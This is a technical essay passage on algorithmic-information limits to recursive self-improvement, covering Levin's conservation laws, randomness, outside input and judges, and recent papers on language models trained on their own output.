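Some parent programs print every q with a probability within a constant factor of the highest possible. One such parent p runs the universal machine on its coin tosses, with p's own text as the condition. The tosses begin with the shortest program for q with probability 2^(−K(q|p)), so p prints q with at least that probability.

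If many successors would serve equally well, their probabilities add. For example, if any of 2⁶⁰ texts would do and each has a K(q|p) of 100 bits, the chance that p prints one of them can be as high as 2⁻⁴⁰, up to a constant factor. This matters for self-improvement because there are usually many ways to write a better program.

For some goals, a large number of acceptable texts doesn't help. Take the third section's solver for the halting problem for programs of at most m bits. Many different texts would be correct solvers, but the procedure described there computes the same string u, of complexity above m, from m and any of them. If p is followed by this procedure, the combination prints u whenever p prints a correct solver. The chance that p prints any correct solver is therefore at most

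2^(K(p) + K(m) − m + O(1)).

For a 10,000-bit parent and m = 20,000, that is about 2⁻⁹⁹⁷⁵, up to a constant factor.

### Why the added bits are not about anything

Yudkowsky's version of the ban exempts systems with a source of true randomness. He noted that a few million random changes to his simulated biology would greatly increase its complexity, because an exact description would have to list them. Changes made for a purpose would add less, since a description could state the purpose instead. But he also remarked that taking in many random bits raises a mind's complexity without necessarily making it better at mathematics.

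Algorithmic mutual information makes this precise. It is defined as

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

which is, up to a constant, the number of bits that x and K(x) save in describing y. If x and y are the same string, it equals K(x). If they have nothing to do with each other, it is close to zero. Levin interprets I(x:y) as a measure of how far the pair is from looking as if two independent processes had produced it.

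Levin's 1974 conservation laws say that processing x can't tell us more about y. In the deterministic law, A is an algorithm that halts on x, and

I(A(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c_A

for every y. The constant depends on A, which could have y stored inside it, but not on x or y.

The random law allows the algorithm to draw a string z as well. As Vereshchagin states it, one algorithm must be able to compute the probability of each z from x. Then, for every x and y,

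average of 2^I(⟨x,z⟩:y) ≤ 2^(I(x:y) + c),

where ⟨x,z⟩ is the pair, and c depends only on the algorithm that computes the probabilities. The string y has to stay the same while z varies. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, the pair has more than I(x:y) + c + n bits of information about y with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

In Levin's 1984 version, z comes from a single distribution that doesn't depend on x, but an algorithm need only be able to approximate its probabilities from below. The proof is short. Let w(x) = 2^(−K(x)), so that 2^I(x:y) = w(x, y) / (w(x) · w(y)). It uses three facts, each true up to a constant factor:

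1. The probability of z is at most w(z), by the coding theorem.
2. w(x) · w(z) is at most w(x, z), because two self-delimiting programs can be joined.
3. The sum of w(x, y, z) over all z is at most w(x, y), also by the coding theorem.

The average is the sum over z of the probability of z times w(x, y, z) / (w(x, z) · w(y)). The first two facts bound each term by w(x, y, z) / (w(x) · w(y)), and the third then bounds the sum by w(x, y) / (w(x) · w(y)), which is 2^I(x:y).

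Levin gives the intuition in one line: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

When a parent program p makes a number of coin tosses set by its own text, x is p and z is the string r of results. A fixed interpreter computes the successor q from p and r. If p copies a million tosses into q, q is almost certainly about a million bits more complex than p. But for any y that doesn't depend on the tosses, the chance that q's information about y exceeds p's by more than 20 bits plus a constant is below one in a million.

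The tosses do carry information about themselves, so if y were a film of the coins landing, the successor would share about a million bits with it.

#### No information ex nihilo

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a related theorem, "No information ex nihilo", in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. It allows an endless supply of coin tosses and a store of background data, which they suggest picturing as a snapshot of the World Wide Web.

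Let b be the background data, an infinite string that the universal machine can consult at any time. A finite program g uses b and coin tosses to write a string t, which the theorem requires to be infinitely long with probability 1. Suppose a random program's output starts with a given string x with probability p when the machine can consult both t and b, and with probability q when it can consult only b. By the theorem's measure, t provides log₂(p/q) bits of information about x beyond what b provides.

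For every finite string x, the average of this number over the tosses is at most the length of g or the information about x that g's text provides beyond b, whichever is smaller, plus a constant that depends only on the universal machine. As in Levin's law, the bound also holds for the logarithm of the average of 2 to the power of the information, so the chance of exceeding this bound by n bits is at most 2⁻ⁿ.

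Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to prediction, showing that a predictor can outperform a universal predictor with access to b only to the extent that its own code contains information about the data beyond b. A predictor whose code includes an endless random tape has infinite complexity but may contain almost no such information. They write that an engineer can give an AI system everything she knows but can't create additional useful information.

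Vereshchagin gives an example of how a similar law for infinite sequences can fail without the condition that the output is infinite. An algorithm receives a number n, prints it, and runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel, printing each result as it arrives. Eventually the last result appears, but the algorithm keeps running because it can't determine whether more will follow. The finite text it leaves behind includes every string of complexity at most n, so the text has complexity at least n − O(1), although the algorithm is short and n takes only about log₂ n bits to specify.

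### A 40-bit secret

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 40 times and hides the result, and a parent program with no input prints a successor that contains a guess. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible results, so the guess has about a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of being right. A more capable parent has exactly the same odds, because the hidden result is independent of the parent's text and of any coin tosses the parent makes. This argument doesn't rely on the theorems, whose additive constants may exceed 40 bits.

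The example also shows why Levin's law averages 2^I. If we ignore partly correct guesses, the successor has 40 bits of information about the secret with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ and none otherwise. The average of 2^I is therefore

2⁻⁴⁰ · 2⁴⁰ + (1 − 2⁻⁴⁰) · 1,

which is just under 2. The rare success has exactly enough weight to raise the average by about one, and the constant c covers this.

The parent could avoid relying on luck by writing a successor that lists all 2⁴⁰ possibilities. The 5.5-terabyte file would contain the secret, but nothing in it would mark the correct entry. The parent could also write 2⁴⁰ successors with a different guess in each. One would be right, but identifying it would take outside information, such as whether a guess opens a lock.

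If a parent that supposedly had no input produces a successor with the right 40 bits, a leak is a more plausible explanation than luck. Levin describes a lottery director whose son wins the main prize ten years in a row. Any other list of ten winners was just as improbable, so classical probability theory gives no rigorous basis for accusing the director afterward. Kolmogorov's answer was that a suspicious outcome has a short description, such as "the director's son every time", while almost all of the equally improbable lists don't.

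### Random variation with an internal test

A parent can also use coin tosses to make variants of itself and keep one that passes a test written in its own code. Mahoney's chess tournament between a program and randomly altered copies worked this way. The variation, test and choice are steps of one randomised program, so the bounds on the probability of printing a particular q and on information about a fixed y still apply.

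Testing randomly generated successors reduces the complexity that the random bits add. Suppose the variants differ in 1,000 random bits, and exactly one in 2²⁰ of them passes the test. The parent draws variants until one passes, which takes about a million draws on average. The chosen variant is equally likely to be any of the 2⁹⁸⁰ that pass. Given the parent, about 980 bits are enough to specify its position in the list of passing variants, and a counting argument shows that few of these variants have much shorter descriptions. A variant chosen without the test would typically add about 1,000 bits.

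A closed parent could try the same variants in dictionary order and print the first that passes the same test. That successor stays within the bound for closed programs. Coin tosses may still save time, because if the first passing variant comes late in dictionary order, the closed parent may have to test far more than a million variants. Levin notes that some search problems are easy for randomised algorithms but seem hard for deterministic ones, such as constructing strings that are incompressible by a measure that can be computed quickly.

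A demanding internal test can require wins against the parent at chess, or a valid proof that a program is correct. A successor that passes is better by that standard, but the test doesn't guarantee anything it leaves out. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature computes a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. A creature survives a day if its function returns that day's input unchanged, and the inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

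If the initial population contains all 19¹⁹ functions equally often, one creature in 6,859 survives the three days by answering correctly on 4, 8 and 11. On the fourth day, the input is one of the other 16 numbers, and only one survivor in 19 gives the right answer, the same as chance, because the survivors' answers to each of those numbers are spread evenly over all 19 possibilities.

The result changes if short programs are more common in the initial population, since "return the input" is very short. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that real evolution had such a bias because simple computations arise more often in nature. A parent program can also draw short programs more often than long ones, but that preference is then part of its text, since fair coin tosses favour no variant over another.

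### Pseudorandom bits

Many programs that seem to toss coins use a pseudorandom generator like the one in the second section. The generator is part of the parent's text, so the only additional input is the seed s, and

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(s) + O(1),

however many bits the generator produces. With a seed written into its source code, the parent is closed. A 64-bit seed drawn from physical noise adds at most 64 bits and a constant.

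The seed's length also limits how many different successors a parent can print. With a 32-bit seed, it can print at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion. If each contains one guess at the 40-bit secret, the guesses cover at most one in 256 possible secrets. For any other secret, the parent fails with every seed.

For the variants with 1,000 random bits, the difference between real and pseudorandom bits is mostly undetectable in practice. A parent with a 64-bit seed can search pseudorandom variants, and if it finds one that passes the test, that winner is at most 64 bits more complex than the parent, plus a constant. With real coin tosses, the winner is about 980 bits more complex. Both winners pass the same test, so about 900 of those 980 bits contribute nothing to passing it. Someone who knows the generator could tell the winners apart by trying every seed, but at a billion seeds per second that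 would take up to 585 years.

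## Outside input

A parent program that reads a file, a sensor or another machine's reply while it runs is not closed, so the bound for closed programs does not apply to it. Let i be the record of every bit that the parent p reads before it prints its successor q and halts. A decoder can reproduce q from p and i.

1. It runs a shortest program for p and obtains the text of p.
2. It runs a shortest program that prints i when given p.
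3. It runs p, supplies the next bits of i whenever p asks for input, and prints what p prints.

The decoder is the same for every p and i, so

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(i|p) + O(1).

For a closed parent, the input i is empty and the bound reduces to the one for closed programs. For a parent that tosses coins, i is the record of the tosses, and K(i|p) is almost always close to the number of tosses.

The input term, K(i|p), counts only information that the parent p could not already compute. Suppose p reads the first million binary digits of π from a file. A short program can compute the digits, and p's own text determines how many it reads, so the file adds only a constant number of bits. A file that repeats part of p's source code adds just as little. K(i|p) is at most the number of bits read plus a constant, as the previous section showed for coin tosses.

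In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter imagines an agent that receives images from a video camera. He assumes about 2¹⁶ bits of input and output per round and a lifetime of 2³² rounds, which comes to 2⁴⁸ bits, or 35 terabytes. But he considers the complexity of the input history more interesting than its length. If a perfect camera films a blank wall for a year, every frame is the same, and the film is hardly more complex than one frame. A real camera's sensor noise makes every frame different, which adds a huge number of bits that carry no information about the wall.

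Outside input adds to a successor q only the information that its parent p passes on, since K(q) is at most K(p) + K(q|p) + O(1). If the parent fits a straight line to a million measurements and passes on only the slope and the intercept, at 32 bits each, K(q) exceeds K(p) by at most 64 bits plus a constant. The successor may still predict the next measurement far better than the parent could before it saw the data.

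### Observations and actions

In a 2016 online discussion of whether Kolmogorov complexity limits a self-improving AI, one participant estimated how many different outputs programs of a given length can produce. N-bit programs that run without contact with the world have about 2^N possible outputs, because there are about 2^N such programs. If a program has also made O bits of observations and taken A bits of actions, the estimate rises to about 2^(N+O+A). The participant called this too high and suggested replacing O+A with the joint entropy of the observations and actions, which is the average number of bits needed to specify both.

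For a deterministic program, the bound does not depend on A. The program's text determines its first action, the text and the first observation determine the second action, and so on. Anyone with the program and the observations can reconstruct every action, so i needs to record only the observations, and there are at most about 2^(N+O) possible results. The entropy version gives the same bound, because the actions have no entropy once the program and the observations are known. For example, 1,000-bit programs that read 100 bits and send a million bits of commands to a motor have at most about 2^1,100 possible histories, whereas the estimate with A allows 2^1,001,100. If a program chooses its actions by tossing coins, the tosses count as input.

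Actions still affect how much a program learns, because they influence which observations it gets. In an example from Lu (2026), *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, a teacher knows a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number, depending on whether the sum of some of the number's last three binary digits is odd. The learner knows the form of the rule but not which of the three digits count, so it lacks 3 bits of information.

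Suppose the teacher's answer is the sum of a number's last two binary digits, with 1 + 1 = 0. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. Whichever of the last three digits count, the answer for 6 is the sum of the answers for 3 and 5, so the learner could have computed it. The three answers give the learner only 2 bits, and a rule that uses only the third digit from the end would fit them equally well. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, the answer supplies the missing bit, and the learner can then answer correctly for every whole number without the teacher.

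In Lu's experiments with 12 hidden bits, every learner needed 12 answers, however it chose its questions. But the way it chose them affected how soon the answers became useful. After the most common inputs changed, a learner that kept revising its method of choosing questions could answer an average of 50% of inputs with certainty during learning, compared with 9% for a learner that kept its old method. A simpler method, which chose the best question from a current sample of inputs, did better than both and took less computation.

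### Inputs that are easy to miss

A program that reads no files can still receive outside input. If it times two versions of a sorting routine and keeps the faster one, each comparison supplies up to one bit, unless the program could have predicted the result by simulating the processor. Reading the date and time as a 64-bit number adds at most 64 bits. Reading a nanosecond clock thousands of times can add a few bits per reading, since delays vary with the temperature and with whatever else the machine is doing. The clock in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine supplies no outside input, because it counts the machine's own steps.

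Hardware can also add information by accident. The result of a program that runs on several processors may depend on which processor finishes first. If a stray particle flips one bit in a gigabyte of memory, it takes 33 bits to specify which one, and additional bits to specify when.

A programmer who rewrites a 60-character line between two generations supplies up to 480 bits, plus the bits needed to specify the line's position. A programmer who only approves each new generation supplies much less. A thousand approvals followed by a refusal can be described by the number 1,000, which takes 20 bits in the code from the first section, plus a constant.

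Some outside sources can answer questions forever without supplying more than a fixed amount. Let E be a deterministic machine, such as a compiler or a proof checker, that starts in a known state and receives nothing except the parent's questions. The parent's text and E's earlier replies determine each question, and E determines each reply, so

K(i|p) ≤ K(E|p) + O(1).

A proof checker with a 50,000-bit description can add at most 50,000 bits plus a constant to the successor's algorithmic information, even if the parent consults it a billion times.

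### An outside judge

Suppose a parent writes 16 candidate successors, an outside judge picks the best, and the parent uses the winner to write the next 16. They repeat this 1,000 times. Each choice takes 4 bits to record, so a decoder that has the parent and 4,000 bits can reproduce the whole process. However large the candidates are, the final successor is therefore at most 4,000 bits more complex than the parent, plus a constant. That is 500 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. If the parent uses coin tosses to write the candidates, the tosses add to the total.

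A predictable judge supplies less information. One who picks the first candidate 90% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other 15 supplies an average of 0.86 bits per choice, or about 860 bits over 1,000 rounds. If the judge follows a computable test T, the choices add at most K(T|p) + O(1) bits over all 1,000 rounds. If the parent's text already contains the test, they add at most O(1) bits, as with the computable stopping tests in the section on the generation number, although an outside judge who runs the test may save the parent time.

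The number of bits does not determine how valuable they are. Let h be the number of programs shorter than 4,000 bits that halt. There are fewer than 2^4,000 programs this short, so h fits into 4,000 bits. Anyone who knows h can run all the programs in parallel until h of them have halted, and can then conclude that the rest never will. A judge who knew h could pass it on through the 1,000 choices by picking, in each round, the candidate whose position encodes the next four bits. The parent could then write a program that decides which of these programs halt, which a closed parent with complexity far below 4,000 bits cannot do. But no algorithm computes such counts in general, and a real judge who picks the candidate with the clearest prose supplies 4,000 bits that only record those preferences.

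### Language models trained on their own output

Several papers from 2026 apply a related inequality to language models, which learn from text to predict the next word and can then generate text themselves. It comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with random quantities. The mutual information I(X;Y), written with a semicolon to distinguish it from the algorithmic I(x:y), is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X. By the data-processing inequality, if someone computes Z from Y, possibly using random numbers that have nothing to do with X, then

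I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use this to explain why training on generated text sometimes works well and sometimes ruins a model. Let X be the structure of the task, Z_t the model after t rounds, and S a signal from outside, such as the results of running a program's tests. Then

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

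The last term is the information S provides about X beyond what the model already contains, so it corresponds to K(i|p) in the successor bound. Without S, the model's information about the task cannot increase. Li and colleagues note that random sampling adds no such information either, but it provides varied candidates to select from using the signal.

They also describe a model trained to judge whether answers met a user's requirements. It had to infer the requirements itself, and each version learned from the previous version's judgements. Although the answers stayed the same, the model accepted fewer of them each round and eventually rejected nearly all. This is an anecdote from unfinished work, without figures.

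Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, study models that write their own questions, answer them and train on the results. They assume that neither the writing nor the training uses any signal about the target ability beyond the model's current parameters, and that the sampling noise is independent of that ability. The data-processing inequality then implies that neither the new training data nor the next model can contain more information about the target ability than the current model does. They note that using outside data, or checking answers against the correct ones, breaks the first assumption.

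In the main test, a model with 4 billion parameters trained for 15 rounds on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose to 43% in round 4 and then fell to about 29%. As its accuracy fell, the average number of different correct solutions it found in eight attempts at a problem dropped from 2.6 to 1.4. Accuracy also rose, leveled off and then fell with five other training methods.

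These results don't confirm the theorem. It implies only that information about the target can't rise, and accuracy did rise in the early rounds, so accuracy and information are different quantities. According to the paper's implementation details, the loop that fell from 43% to 29% checked its answers against the correct ones, so it wasn't closed. R-Zero, a method that treats the model's most frequent answer as correct, is closer to a closed loop but fell less, from 48.7% to 44.3%. The two loops also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that outside answers do harm, but the lack of an outside signal can't fully explain the decline.

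Stopping in time prevented most of the loss. Averaged over the six methods, accuracy was 39.0% after the last round. Using a separate set of test problems to decide when to stop, and keeping the best version, gave 47.0%. Choosing one of 15 rounds supplies fewer than 4 bits of information. Wang and colleagues' rule stops when a round's generated data differs little from the previous round's. It reached 46.3% without an outside test.

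When training on the model's own questions stopped helping, the researchers continued with questions from public mathematics collections, and the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. The model wrote and checked the answers itself, so only the questions came from outside.

Zenil and colleagues ask how much outside correction such a loop needs. A model trained only to imitate its predecessor can at best become an exact copy, so imitation alone gives no direction for improvement. Training on finite samples also reduces diversity. In a simple mathematical model where each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of 1,000 items from the previous one, expected diversity falls to 37% of its original value after 1,000 generations.

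If a share α of each new generation's distribution comes from a fixed outside source and sampling error is negligible, each round multiplies the difference from that source by 1 − α. The share can shrink toward zero and still remove the whole difference, provided that the shares add up to infinity. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only about a thousandth of the difference is left after 1,000 rounds. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, whose sum is finite, the difference never falls below half its original size. Zenil and colleagues therefore reject the stronger claim that the outside share has to stay above some fixed minimum.

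### How Shannon's inequality differs from the algorithmic one

Shannon's data-processing inequality is about averages over a probability distribution, while the inequality for K applies to individual strings. A mathematical fact, such as the correct answer to a fixed arithmetic problem, isn't random, so it has zero entropy and Shannon's inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. It therefore doesn't rule out a model getting better at arithmetic by computing for longer. It does set a limit in the case of Lu's teacher, if the three hidden bits are random. The learner then starts with no information about them and can gain at most one bit per answer.

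Unlike Shannon's inequality, the algorithmic one includes a term for the complexity of the function. Suppose X is a random 1,000-bit string and f is the function from the second section that ignores its input and prints y. The output is the same whatever X is, so it has no Shannon information about X. But if X happens to equal y, the output and X share about 1,000 bits of algorithmic information, which came from the text of f. Shannon's inequality doesn't need a term for this because it assumes that whoever chose f had no information about X except through the data.

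The bound on K limits all the information in the successor, including noise, whereas Shannon's inequality limits only information about X. Levin's conservation laws, from the previous section, are the closer algorithmic counterpart to Shannon's inequality, but they apply to individual strings and include a constant that depends on the algorithm.

### Are real systems ever closed?

Mahoney's definition of recursive self-improvement rules out any outside information not available at the start. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes the message in which Mahoney gave examples. Mahoney accepted books on how to write books, computer-aided design of faster computers, and genetically engineering humans for larger brains. He excluded machine learning, education, evolution and economic development because, he argued, the agents making the improvement must know the goal and be able to test their own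 progress towards it. A teacher, for instance, has different goals from a student.

Some of the examples he accepted don't meet his condition on information. Engineers who design faster computers learn from measurements of the chips they make. Finding out whether people with larger brains think better requires observing some of them. Even if an agent knows the goal and writes the test itself, the result is outside information if the agent couldn't have computed it beforehand.

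McCabe had dismissed the issue three months earlier, writing that the input to any real-world device will have "a huge complexity anyway" and that the question is therefore moot. He is right about total complexity. A connection of one megabit per second can deliver 10 million bits in ten seconds, enough to double the complexity of a 10-million-bit parent, and 86 billion bits in a day.

Current research also relies heavily on outside signals. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard. In most cases a program generates the signal, while people check the results and decide what to deploy. They also found that almost every new system that criticises its own answers uses something external, such as running code or looking up documents. The survey covers the leading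 AI companies' work only as far as they publish it.

"Closed" has several meanings in this debate. For Chen and colleagues, a loop is closed if no person reviews the changes, even if the system reads test results. For Zenil and colleagues, it is closed if the model itself supplies the data, the goals and the evaluation. They don't consider a Go program closed when it learns by playing against itself, because the rules and the winning condition don't depend on how it currently plays. Under the definition used for the successor bound, the same program is closed if its code contains the rules and a fixed random seed.

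Parts of real systems satisfy that definition for a while. A training run that uses a fixed seed, stored files and deterministic hardware reads nothing new if we count the files as part of the parent. The complexity of the resulting model is then at most that of the code and files together, plus a constant. If we treat the files as input instead, the limit is the same, but their bits count toward K(i|p) rather than K(p). We could even include the programmers and everything they consult in the parent, but K(p) would then be so large that the bound would hardly restrict anything.

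McCabe's argument is weaker for information about a particular subject, because most of the bits from a camera or network connection may be noise or irrelevant to it. By Levin's law, a successor can have at most a constant amount more information about a fixed string than its parent and the parent's input jointly contain. Reading weather reports for a year makes a parent no more likely to guess the previous section's 40-bit secret.
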